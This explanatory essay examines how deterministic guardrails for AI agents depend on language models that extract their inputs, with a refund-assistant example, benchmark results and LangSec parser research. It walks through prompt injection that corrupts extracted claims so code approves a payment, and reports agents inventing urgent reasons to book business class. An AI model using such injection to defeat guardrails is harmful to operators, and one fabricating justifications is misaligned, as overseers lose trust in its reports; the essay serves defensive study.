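# How deterministic guardrails depend on the model that extracts their inputs

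## What is a deterministic guardrail, and where does it get its inputs?

A deterministic (or symbolic) guardrail is ordinary program code, outside an AI model, that allows or blocks the model's actions by fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. These guardrails matter most where a wrong action costs money or does harm, such as where an AI system can issue refunds, cancel airline tickets or order medication. The rules are often short enough for a programmer to read and test in full, but their inputs are harder to verify. For example, a refund rule needs an amount and a date, and in several current systems a language model extracts such values from a message that a customer, or an attacker, wrote.

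### Agents and tool calls

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. An *agent* is a system that lets such a model act through tools, such as a database query, a payment service or a command line. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. At each step the model either replies in text or calls a tool, and the tool's output is added to the text the model reads before its next step. A *tool call* is a structured request that names a tool and gives its *arguments*, the values the tool needs to run. An airline's cancellation tool might take a single argument, the ticket number. The model chooses which tool to call, when to call it and what arguments to give it.

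Hong and her co-authors, software engineering researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones. A general-purpose agent can browse the web or edit files for almost any task. A domain-specific agent has a narrow job and only the tools for that job, like an airline booking assistant that can access only the reservation system. This matters for guardrails because an airline can list most of what its booking assistant must never do, but completing such a list for a general-purpose agent would be very hard.

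### Judgement by a model and judgement by code

A *neural guardrail* is a second model that reads an agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and judges whether they are safe. It can handle vague standards and unfamiliar wording, but its verdict is a learned estimate, so it can make a forbidden action less likely without ruling it out. A deterministic guardrail applies a written rule and blocks the action if the rule's condition fails, however persuasive the surrounding text is.

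Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a service of the second type. It intercepts an agent's tool calls at a gateway that AWS describes as outside the agent's code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a rule, written in the permissions language Cedar, that permits a refund when the logged-in user is "John" and the amount is below $500. The service denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it.

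The example states a limit of "$500 or less", but its code tests for less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. Anyone who reads the line can find and correct the error, which is a large part of the appeal of rules in code. Nobody can inspect a neural guardrail this way. The rule takes the username from a login token and the amount from an argument the model wrote in the agent's tool call.

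### The case for deterministic guardrails

Hong and her co-authors examined how far such rules can go in three linked studies. They began with benchmarks, the test sets that researchers use to compare agents. From 553 candidate papers, they selected 80 benchmarks of agent security or safety and looked for requirements that someone could check against an agent's actions. They found no requirements in 61% of the benchmarks. Another 24% had only broad goals, such as an instruction to refuse anything unsafe, without defining "unsafe". Code can only enforce rules that someone has written down, and these 85% lack a concrete policy. Only seven benchmarks had checkable rules. In five of those, all for domain-specific agents, the rules applied to the agent across all its tasks. The researchers acknowledge that benchmarks may reflect what academics attend to more than what companies need.

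In the second study, researchers assessed how many written requirements code could enforce in three benchmarks: τ²-Bench, which covers customer service; CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant; and MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they had language models generate one. After excluding sentences that did not state a requirement for the agent, they judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements in τ²-Bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench, or 93 of 126 (74%) overall. For the two policies that people wrote, the share was 59 of 69 (86%).

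Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. These checks validate a tool call's arguments, restrict its format, ask the user to confirm through a fixed dialogue, or display a fixed reply. The other five requirements need code that tracks the order of calls or the flow of information.

The requirements that were hard to express in code concerned tone, fabricated information, certain procedures and common sense. For example, one τ²-Bench rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. As a cruder substitute, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A developer could also have a model read the conversation and record in a yes-or-no field whether the customer asked, then write a rule that checks the field. That rule would be deterministic, but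 it would still depend on the model's judgement of whether the customer asked.

In the third study, the researchers ran agents with and without the guardrails. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt, the text that instructs the model.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrail | Task success, no guardrail | Task success, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline), GPT-4o | 52% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
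| τ²-Bench (airline), GPT-5 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 0.59 | 0.67 |

In a further set of medical tasks, a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent. Without guardrails, the violation rate was 62%, and it reached 78% when the agent had to write its own web requests. With guardrails, the rate was zero throughout. The zero follows from the design, because the same code blocks violations and counts them. A call with a false argument would count as compliant if the argument satisfied the rule.

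Success rates rose in all four comparisons, although the two gains on τ²-Bench were too small to distinguish from chance. This is the more informative result, because many people expect guardrails to hinder agents. Based on the agents' records, Hong and colleagues suggest that success may have risen because a blocked call returned an error message giving the reason, so the agent could then try something permissible.

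Other results are less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one experiment in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes. The reviewers caution that this finding rests on a single study. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five smaller models on τ²-Bench, in which task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guardrail only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also returned the broken rule and a hint. On a second benchmark, where the agent had no permission to change any records, success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of the loss seems to come from how much the rules forbid and what the agent learns from a refusal. Checking a call in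 code need not lower task success much in itself.

### Slots and the model that fills them

A rule operates on named fields, here called *slots*, rather than on prose. Each slot, such as an amount or an order number, must have a value before the rule or the tool can run. *Slot filling* is the extraction of those values from free text, and the *extractor* is the model that does it. The extractor may be the agent itself, when it writes the arguments of a tool call, or a separate model used only for extraction.

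Agent Script, Salesforce's language for building customer-service agents, shows in the code where each input comes from. In an example from *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026), an order lookup takes three arguments. Three dots after the order number mean that the model should fill that slot with a value it extracts from the conversation. The customer number instead comes from a stored variable, and the maximum number of results is a constant, 10.

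A stored variable is not necessarily a safer source, however. Elsewhere in the same tutorial, the model extracts a customer's email address from the conversation and saves it as a variable, and fixed conditions can later read variables like this. A developer has to trace such a value back to where it entered the system to know how far to trust it. The language fixes where some values come from. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, a "linked" variable takes its value from a source such as the messaging session, and the agent cannot set it.

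Research prototypes also use a model to supply the code's inputs. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that follow office procedures, such as the rules for booking business travel. Its deterministic evaluator works on structured data, so a separate "labeler" model first turns the request into fields. In the paper's running example, the labeler produces a trip from Toronto to Chicago with the class set to business and the urgency set to false. The policy allows business class only when the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available, so the code refuses the booking.

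The urgency field matters because Anand and colleagues often saw unguarded agents invent an urgent reason so they could book business class. A separate labeler that works from the original request gives the agent less opportunity to do this. The labeler is still a language model, however, and the researchers concede that it adds "a layer of variability". In their tests, small commercial models labeled well enough, but open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) struggled unless the researchers trained them for the task. The tests measured compliance with procedures, not resistance to an attacker.

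Even the guardrails in the Carnegie Mellon study depend on the model for some inputs. To enforce some rules, the researchers had to add arguments to 6 of 16 tools in τ²-Bench and 6 of 8 in MedAgentBench. For example, they added a user number to the airline's cancellation tool so that code could compare it with the ticket's owner in the airline's database, but the agent supplies that number. Sankar and colleagues instead draw the facts their rules need from the company's records and the log of earlier events, so a sentence in a message cannot establish, for example, that the customer has approved a purchase.

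### Prompt injection

Extractors make mistakes on ordinary text, but text written to mislead them is the more serious concern. *Prompt injection* is text in a model's input, written by an attacker, that makes the model depart from its task. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in an outside source that the model will later read, such as a web page or a document. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve the application.

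Both sources attribute the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through one channel. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is misleading. Database programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such division and simply predicts what follows in a sequence of text. David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely, and advises developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do.

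This advice is sensible, and a spending limit in code will hold however a request is worded. But when a safeguard takes its inputs from an extractor, an attacker's text can still affect the safeguard through the slots the extractor fills.

### A refund assistant

For example, a shop's assistant might handle refund requests by email. The shop pays only if the amount is at most $200, the purchase is at most 30 days old and the customer has returned the item. A customer writes about a $180 item, bought 74 days ago and not returned.

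The email arrives, and the extractor reads it and fills three slots: the amount in dollars, the days since purchase, and whether the item is back. The guardrail then evaluates one condition:

amount ≤ 200 and days ≤ 30 and returned = true

If the condition holds, the code allows the call to the payment tool, and the tool sends the money. Otherwise, the code blocks the call. Now suppose the email also contains injected text that causes the extractor to output a different age and return status.

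| Slot | Rule | Correct extraction | Corrupted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | at most 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Days since purchase | at most 30 | 74 | 12 |
| Item returned | must be true | false | true |
| **Verdict** | | **refuse** | **pay** |

The correct values fail two of the three tests, so the shop keeps its money, but the corrupted values pass all three and the code approves the payment. A check on types and ranges would accept both columns. In the corrupted one, 12 is a whole number in a reasonable range, "true" is one of the two values the third slot allows, and the amount is accurate. The code applied the shop's policy correctly, but to false information about the purchase. An extractor that misread a date and a sentence about the return would have produced the same payment without an attacker.

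In NIST's terms, the injection is direct if the customer is the assistant's main user, for example in a chat window, and indirect if the assistant works for the shop's staff and finds the email in their inbox. The guardrail's verdict is the same either way. The shop could make the guardrail more reliable by reading the purchase date and return status from its own order system, which the customer cannot edit, but the order number used for the lookup would still come from the email.

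## What does a fixed rule guarantee when a model fills in its inputs?

The refund assistant paid a customer who did not qualify, although its code contained no error. To state what the code guaranteed, let x be the text of the email, E the extractor, and s = E(x) the slot values it produces. Let w be the true values of the same fields, as a careful clerk with access to the shop's records would enter them. The policy P returns true or false for any set of values.

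The code allows a payment only if P(s) is true. The shop wants a payment only if P(w) is true. The two conditions agree whenever s = w, so the shop has a conditional guarantee: if the extraction is correct, no payment breaks the policy. A violation is the event that

P(E(x)) is true and P(w) is false.

In the example, w was (180, 74, false) and E(x) was (180, 12, true). Many extraction errors are harmless by this definition. If the extractor's only error had been to misread 74 days as 70, the code would still have refused the refund. If it had misread an eligible customer's 12 days as 74, the shop would have wrongly refused a refund, which is bad service but not a breach of the policy. The dangerous errors, which an attacker will look for, are those that turn a refusal into an approval.

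### Why 99% accuracy sets no limit

Suppose the shop tests its extractor on 10,000 ordinary emails and finds every slot correct in 99% of them. If later emails resemble the test emails, violations should occur in about 1% of cases at most, because every violation requires an extraction error. Formally, the test estimates a probability over emails drawn from some distribution D:

Pr[E(x) ≠ w] ≈ 0.01, for x drawn from D.

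A customer who wants to deceive the extractor chooses x instead of drawing it from D, so the guardrail can be defeated if the customer can produce any text that makes P(E(x)) true while P(w) is false. A sample of 10,000 ordinary emails may contain nothing like that text, yet the attacker can send it every time. An attacker can also succeed by trying repeatedly. With an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

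Published accuracy figures need the same careful reading. AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a statement, such as a chatbot's answer, follows from a company's written policy. Language models translate the policy and the statement into logic, and a solver, a program that decides logical questions, compares them. An, Bayless and colleagues report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that the service exceeds 99% "soundness", which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. They ran 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each and counted 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%.

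Only 558 of those decisions concerned answers that the service should not have approved, and the error rate among these was 1.8%. The service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. The researchers report this rate alongside soundness because a checker that approved nothing would score 100% for soundness. They produced most of the faulty answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a conclusion, and they caution that real model errors may look different. No attacker wrote any of the faulty answers, so the 99.4% measured on this mix of cases doesn't limit how high the error rate could be for text deliberately chosen to cause errors.

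### Arguments, claims and rules

The damage a wrong value can do depends on whether the model supplies the action's arguments, claims about the world, or the rules themselves.

When the model passes a sum to the payment tool as an argument, the guardrail checks that sum and the tool pays it, so a $200 limit holds whatever the email contains. The model can still choose the wrong sum below the limit, or the wrong recipient if no rule covers recipients. If the tool extracted the sum from the email again instead of using the value the guardrail checked, the check would no longer limit the payment.

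A claim about the world, such as the number of days since purchase, affects only the rule's decision. It doesn't change what the payment tool does, so nothing in the action itself will expose a false number. A sample rule in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and AWS says that the service will deny any such refund. But the rule reads the order date from the model's tool call, so the rule alone guarantees only that no refund goes through with a *stated* date more than 90 days old. A stronger guarantee would require the refund tool or another check to compare the date with the order record.

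The same field can be an argument in one tool and a claim in another. Another sample rule from AWS allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items. If the call places the order, the quantity is an argument, and a customer who gets the discount has ordered at least 50 items. If the call only applies the discount to an existing order, the quantity is a claim about that order.

A model may also write the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions, tool definitions and policy documents into rules in the policy language Cedar. Ordinary code checks the generated rules for faulty syntax, contradictions and conditions that have no effect, and a second model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the originals. AWS offers a similar feature. The coded checks catch mistakes, but they can miss a refund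 limit written as $5,000 instead of $500, because the wrong limit is still valid syntax and doesn't contradict another rule.

Translation errors are common enough to matter. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models translated plain language into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. An and colleagues describe a subtler error in the translation of an airline's refund policy. The policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation produced two rules that contradicted each other for those passengers. The service detected the contradiction, but people had to resolve it. After several hours of human revision, wrong approvals on 62 test cases fell from two to none.

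A false rule corrupts every verdict it affects until someone corrects it, whereas a false claim corrupts only one. But staff can review rules before the system goes live, which they can't do for claims that arrive later, such as in an email. The source documents for rules also usually come from the operator, although an attacker who could edit one might plant an injection there.

The inputs of the refund assistant sort as follows.

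| Input | Kind | Result of a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Argument | The shop pays the wrong sum, up to $200 |
| Days since purchase | Claim | The shop pays for an old purchase |
| Item returned | Claim | The shop pays while the customer keeps the item |
| Limits of $200 and 30 days | Rules, here written by staff | The code applies the wrong policy to every request |

The refund amount is an argument, but it also implies that the customer paid that much. If the item cost $40 and the model fills in 180, the $200 limit allows the refund and the shop loses $140. To prevent this, the code would need the price from the shop's order system.

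The code can instead look up the purchase date and return status by order number. The order number then acts as an argument, provided that the code refunds that same order and confirms that it belongs to the logged-in customer. If both conditions hold, a wrong number can at worst refund another of the customer's own eligible orders.

### Where the trust has moved

In computer security, the *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines it as the "components whose compromise undermines system security". A *reference monitor* is the component that decides whether each action may proceed. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor placed around an agent, gives the three classic requirements: a reference monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to validate.

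The refund rule can meet all three requirements for a reference monitor. It runs outside the agent, every payment call can pass through it, and a programmer can test its three comparisons exhaustively near their limits. The guarantee the shop wants determines whether the extractor is part of the trusted computing base. The code enforces P(s) even if the extractor outputs nonsense, so the shop doesn't have to trust the extractor for that guarantee. But one false claim is enough to break P(w), which makes the extractor part of the trusted computing base. It then fails two of the requirements, because an attacker's text can change its output and nobody can validate a large neural network as they would three comparisons.

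*APPA* (2026), a design that labels data by who may read it and how far to trust it, keeps the model outside the trusted computing base. That base includes the description of each tool and the code that cleans and validates data. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) also keeps models and classifiers outside. It adds that when a policy relies on a classifier's judgement, deterministic enforcement applies to the policy's outcome and not to the classifier. In the notation above, this guarantees P(s).

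*AgentKernel* (2026) counts two model-based classifiers as trusted parts because their decisions affect what the agent reads and which actions it may take. It makes reducing reliance on these classifiers a priority. Counting them as trusted is better for an operator who cares about P(w), since a false verdict from either classifier can let a forbidden action through, regardless of where a diagram places that classifier.

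Many guardrails *fail closed*, meaning they block the action when a value is missing or malformed. Failing closed does not protect against a false value in the correct format, or against a relevant fact that nobody created a slot for. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), which proves safety properties for agents that change shared records, limits its proofs to cases where the system has captured every fact the action depends on. If the system omits one, the design does not guarantee that the action will fail closed.

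### Is a bounded set of actions enough?

An operator could reply that false claims do not matter as long as the worst permitted action is tolerable. AWS makes a version of this argument when it describes its rules as a "safety envelope" within which an agent can operate freely. Some limits do not depend on extracted claims at all. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, gives the example of an agent with read-only access to a resource, which cannot write to that resource whatever the model decides.

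How much protection remains in the refund case? Split the slots into arguments, a, and claims, c. If an attacker can make the extractor output any claims, the code guarantees only that

P(a, c) is true for some possible c.

Against that attacker, the refund policy guarantees only that amount ≤ 200. The conditions about the purchase date and the return give the shop no added protection.

A shop might accept the occasional undeserved refund of up to $200, but the limit applies to each call, so 50 emails that each obtain $180 would cost $9,000. A daily limit would cap each day's losses if the code took the running total from the shop's own payment records. *APPA* allows an operator to add such spending totals to the trusted computing base.

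In other settings, a tolerable bound is harder to find. A normal dose of a common drug can seriously harm a patient who is allergic to it, so a dose limit still relies on the claim that the patient has no allergy. An operator can restrict the permitted actions to harmless ones, but this may remove the useful ones too. Sankar and colleagues tested a guardrail that barred agents from changing any records, using a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks called DTap, and found that its effect on legitimate tasks varied by domain. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, the success rate on those tasks was 75.1% without the guardrail and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In travel, the success rate fell to zero for both direct attacks, from 64.3%, and legitimate tasks, from 66.6%.

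A fixed rule is enough protection if the operator can accept the worst action it permits, even repeated many times, but not if the policy is meant to separate good actions from bad ones that use the same tool call. For example, a $180 refund is the same call whether or not the customer has returned the item.

### How builders state the limit

According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the solver's check is mathematically sound if the translation into logic is correct. However, the translation may contain errors, even though AWS compares translations from several models.

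In AWS's example, an employee asks about parental leave and mentions working full-time and having been employed for 18 months. The policy grants leave to full-time employees who have been employed for more than 12 months. AWS's service translates the employee's statements into premises, finds that the premises and the rule together imply eligibility, and marks the chatbot's "yes" as VALID. It does not check the statements against personnel records, so an employee of three months who wrote "18 months" would get the same result. Better extraction would not prevent this, because the error is in what the employee wrote, not in the translation.

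AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The checks don't protect against prompt injection because the service validates manipulated content as submitted. AWS recommends separate content filters to detect injection. A VALID result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The service might mark the claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. The checks only report their findings, and the customer's application must decide whether to block anything. The service therefore becomes a deterministic guardrail only when a developer adds code that acts on the result.

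Oracle states a similar condition for a proposed design in which coded rules check an AI assistant's plans for managing cloud servers. The design's effectiveness depends on the quality and coverage of the rules and on the accuracy of the facts they receive. One of Oracle's sample rules forbids deleting a production server without an approved change request. If the system wrongly recorded a production server as a test server, that rule would not stop the assistant from deleting it without approval.

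Google's tools receive arguments from the model and a separate "tool context" that the developer can set. Google suggests that developers use this context to check the model's behaviour. In one example, code compares the user number in a tool call with the number stored for the session and blocks the call if they differ. Google warns that checks on a call's parameters may not work when the information a rule needs is not visible in those parameters.

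### What LeanGuard proves, and which attacks remain

LeanGuard, a guardrail by Sankar and colleagues, has one of the strongest formal guarantees of this type. Its rules are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a tool call only if at least one permission covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and every check runs without error. The researchers proved that the running code follows the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history of events.

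The proof covers the step from inputs to verdict. The wider guarantee that the agent cannot cause a forbidden change also requires the *adapter*, the program that reads the company's records, to report them accurately and every consequential call to pass through LeanGuard. "Forbidden" here means forbidden by the written rules. A language model helped draft the rules for τ²-Bench from the benchmark's policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The proofs would not reveal any mistake the researchers missed.

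On τ²-Bench, agents without a guardrail executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. Agents with LeanGuard executed none, and none of the 1,702 calls it stopped took effect. This result follows from the guardrail's design, as it did in the Carnegie Mellon study.

The DTap results are more informative because the benchmark checks separately whether an attack succeeded. Direct prompt injection succeeded in 57.9% of cases without LeanGuard and in 5.9% (163 of 2,747) with it. The success rate for indirect injection fell from 22.3% to 3.8% (126 of 3,304). These rates leave out about 14% of the guarded runs, which the benchmark could not score, often because a conversation grew too long or the judging model rejected the answer.

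None of the remaining successes involved a forbidden action. Across all 289 successes, direct and indirect, the harm was in the text of the agent's reply, and LeanGuard approved no call that changed a record. It approved only calls that read information in 131 cases and no calls at all in the other 158.

Of the 163 direct successes, 115 were medical, 32 were in customer service and 16 were in telecom. The medical cases involved expensive drugs (30), manipulated diagnoses (27), high-cost billing (24), ignored allergies (19) and upcoding, or billing for a costlier service than the patient received (15). In the other domains, agents misstated a company's policy or the amount of a bill, for example. Successful medical attacks that needed a tool call, such as ordering excessive tests, fell to zero.

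The remaining 5.9% therefore comes from an output that LeanGuard does not check, not from corrupted slots. The result also does not show how LeanGuard would handle false claims about a customer or an order, because the agents had no permission to change records and so a false claim could not lead to a change. Sankar and colleagues describe the zero attack rates in domains that depend on such changes as an upper bound on protection.

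Their τ²-Bench experiments did include one extracted claim about whether the customer had agreed to an action. In LeanGuard's design, the customer confirms on a trusted screen, and the code ties that confirmation to one exact action and lets the agent use it once. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the screen and produced the confirmation from the conversation and other records. The researchers' proof does not cover this conversion. They reviewed 88 runs that a judging model had flagged and found a small number with incorrect confirmations, including one that omitted the customer's payment limit. None of these runs involved an attacker. LeanGuard correctly found a matching confirmation on record, but the record did not match what the customer had agreed to.

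## What has language-theoretic security found about parsers that guard trusted code?

Long before language models, ordinary programs had to turn text from strangers into values that trusted code could act on. A web server does this with every request and a database with every query. They use a *parser*, which splits a string of characters into pieces and determines how they fit together. Ordinary parsers are deterministic and programmers can read their source code, yet attackers have exploited them for decades. *Language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, is research that tries to explain why and to give developers rules that prevent these attacks.

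In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues blame the design of input formats more than careless programmers. Some formats are so complicated that no program can reliably separate valid input from invalid. In their view, no number of added checks can secure a system that accepts such a format.

### Valid input as a formal language

In formal language theory, a *language* is a set of strings, and a *grammar* is a finite list of rules that generates exactly the strings in a language. All strings of digits form a language, as do well-formed web addresses. Under the LangSec approach, developers define a program's valid inputs as a language and then build a *recogniser*, a program that accepts every string in the language and rejects all others.

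The recogniser must finish checking an input before any other code acts on it. Under the field's mission statement, *LangSec*, the recogniser rejects any input that does not conform and converts the rest into structured data, such as an object with named fields. The code behind the recogniser uses those fields, never the raw string. If the last line of an order form is malformed, the recogniser rejects the form before the shop's code reserves any stock or charges a card.

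Code that handles valid input relies on assumptions, for example that a name fits in the memory reserved for it. Input that breaks an assumption can push the program into states its programmer never planned for, and an attacker who chooses the input carefully can steer the program through them. Sassaman and colleagues therefore describe an exploit as a program written as input. It runs on a *weird machine*, their term for the bugs and borrowed features that the exploit uses.

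### What becomes undecidable

The *Chomsky hierarchy* ranks languages by the simplest type of machine that can recognise them. The table splits the context-free class in two because LangSec's boundary between safe and unsafe languages falls within it.

| Class of language | Example | Machine needed | Can an algorithm always tell whether two grammars define the same language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Strings made only of digits | Finite-state machine, with a fixed amount of memory | Yes |
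| Deterministic context-free | Brackets that balance at any depth | Pushdown automaton, which adds a stack | Yes |
| Context-free in general | Even-length palindromes, such as "abba" | Pushdown automaton that can guess | No |
| Context-sensitive | Equal runs of three letters, such as "aabbcc" | Linear bounded automaton, with memory in proportion to the input | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Programs that eventually stop | Turing machine, with unlimited memory | No |

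A pushdown automaton stores items on a stack and can reach only the one it added last, which is enough to match each closing bracket to its opening one. To recognise palindromes, it also has to guess where the middle is, because nothing in the string marks it. No deterministic pushdown automaton recognises even-length palindromes, although they have an unambiguous grammar, meaning one that gives each string only one structure. Sassaman and colleagues are therefore not quite right to place the boundary between languages that deterministic pushdown automata can recognise and those that require guessing at the point where grammars become ambiguous.

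A question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. For the first four classes, an algorithm can always decide whether a string is valid. For recursively enumerable languages, a machine can confirm a valid string but may run forever on an invalid one.

Formats that can contain programs raise a related problem. A parser can check the syntax of a script in a web page, but no algorithm can decide in general whether the script will do harm. Similarly, databases can parse recursive queries in SQL, the database query language, but these queries can express any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general what one will do when it runs. LangSec writers sometimes confuse the two questions, as Sassaman and colleagues do when they call it hopeless to validate SQL now that it has recursive queries.

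An algorithm can always decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars define the same language, but no algorithm can do this for all context-free grammars. This is LangSec's main reason for preferring formats that are deterministic context-free or simpler. If security depends on two programs reading a message the same way, developers should at least be able to check that they do. However, Alata and Gimenez note in *Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design* that no algorithm can always tell whether one deterministic context-free language contains another. A developer would need to know this to confirm that a guard accepts only messages the tool behind it also accepts.

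Undecidability rules out a general method for deciding whether two parsers are equivalent, but it may still be possible to prove equivalence for a particular pair. Such a proof would show only that the parsers accept the same strings, and they could still extract different values from them.

### When two parsers read the same input differently

A *parser differential* occurs when two programs interpret the same input differently. Sassaman and colleagues give an example from web certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site. An authority checks that an applicant owns a site's name and then signs a certificate for it. When a certificate contained several names, the software library OpenSSL returned only the first, while Internet Explorer also accepted the later ones. An attacker could therefore get a certificate signed for a harmless site and use it to impersonate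 a bank, without having to crash either program or make it run the attacker's code.

Security monitors had the same weakness earlier. In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham showed that an attacker could send network traffic so that the monitor reassembled and inspected one message while the target computer received another.

### Seven classes of error

*The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) sorts such mistakes into seven classes. One class covers parsers that interpret the same input differently, and it includes the Android "Master Key" bugs. Android phones checked the signature on an app package with a Java program and installed the package with a C++ program. The two programs read the package's contents differently, so an attacker could get the phone to verify one set of files and install another. The fix eventually included using the same parser for both steps.

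*Shotgun parsing* scatters input checks through the code that processes the input, in the hope that one of them will catch each bad case. When a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of the input. Momot and colleagues count a 2016 flaw in the web framework Rails as an example. A developer had not filtered the dots in file paths, which let attackers reach files outside the intended folder. Since nobody had defined a valid path, the operating system became the only check, and it had no information about which files were meant to be public.

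Another class of flaw is input-handling code that can perform more kinds of computation than its task needs. The search engine Elasticsearch let users include scripts in their queries, written in the general-purpose programming language Groovy. The developers tried to filter out dangerous scripts but missed a language feature that let an attacker run any code on the server. Momot and colleagues say a small language built only for searching would almost certainly have avoided this. They put languages that are themselves too complex in a separate class. One of their examples is Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose contracts can express any computation. An attacker used recursion in a contract to take funds from an Ethereum investment scheme called The DAO.

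The remaining classes concern what a format's definition leaves open and what a program does with input that breaks it:

- *Incomplete specification.* An old encryption standard explained how to handle a key sent partly in the clear but said little about when to allow one. OpenSSL implemented the standard faithfully and was exploitable as a result.
- *Overloaded field.* In NTP, the protocol that sets computers' clocks, a field that named the sender's key could also signal that no authentication was necessary. The sender filled in that field, so an attacker could switch off the check.
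- *Permissive processing of invalid input.* In the Heartbleed bug, a request stated a length greater than that of the data it contained. OpenSSL answered anyway and returned whatever was next in its memory.

The NTP flaw is the closest to the refund assistant's problem because the check ran as designed, but the value that decided its result came from the person it was meant to check.

To estimate how common such errors are, Momot and colleagues read the reports of all 47 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that a design free of the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them (74%). They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. Most of the 12 that such a design would not have prevented involved cryptography or the timing of parallel operations. The researchers made these judgements after the fact and about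 one library, so the 74% is a rough guide to what better parsing could achieve, not a measured reduction in flaws.

### Flaws in processing and flaws in forwarding

A program can parse its own input correctly and still pass a dangerous string to another system. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) separates *processing flaws*, such as a PDF viewer that corrupts its memory while reading a malformed file, from *forwarding flaws*, in which an application passes an attacker's text to a system that does something harmful with it. SQL injection is the standard example of a forwarding flaw. The database has no bug and parses the query correctly, but the application has given an outsider access to a powerful feature. Poll's slides *Secure input handling* (2022) call the two problems "buggy parsing" and "unintended parsing".

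Poll argues that most LangSec work has dealt with processing flaws, and that removing every parser bug would leave forwarding flaws in place. Some LangSec rules are also harder to follow when input is forwarded. For example, a database must parse the queries it receives, so the application in front of it cannot do all the parsing.

Many developers tried to solve the problem by *escaping*, which means adding characters that make the receiving system treat the next character as ordinary text. The right escape depends on where the text is going, since a file path, a web page and a database query each have different special characters. When a program escapes its input on arrival, the destination is often not yet known. The programming language PHP had a setting that escaped all incoming data the same way until its developers removed it in 2012.

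Poll attributes much of the trouble to using plain strings for everything. A string variable might hold an email address, a web page or a database command, and the next program can't determine from its type which of these it holds or whether anyone has checked it.

### When input becomes a command

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gave the first formal definition of the difference between an injected command and ordinary data. The definition uses the *parse tree*, a diagram of how a grammar groups the parts of a string.

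In their example, a shop lets customers look up their saved credit cards. The application inserts a username and the number of a card type into a query. For the user John and card type 2, the query's condition is:

uname = 'John' AND cardtype = 2

Suppose instead that an attacker enters "2 OR T" as the card type, where T stands for any condition that is always true. SQL groups AND before OR, so the two parse trees, in simplified form, are:

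```
Ordinary input: 2          Malicious input: 2 OR T

AND                        OR
├─ uname = 'John'          ├─ AND
└─ cardtype = 2            │  ├─ uname = 'John'
                           │  └─ cardtype = 2
                           └─ T
```

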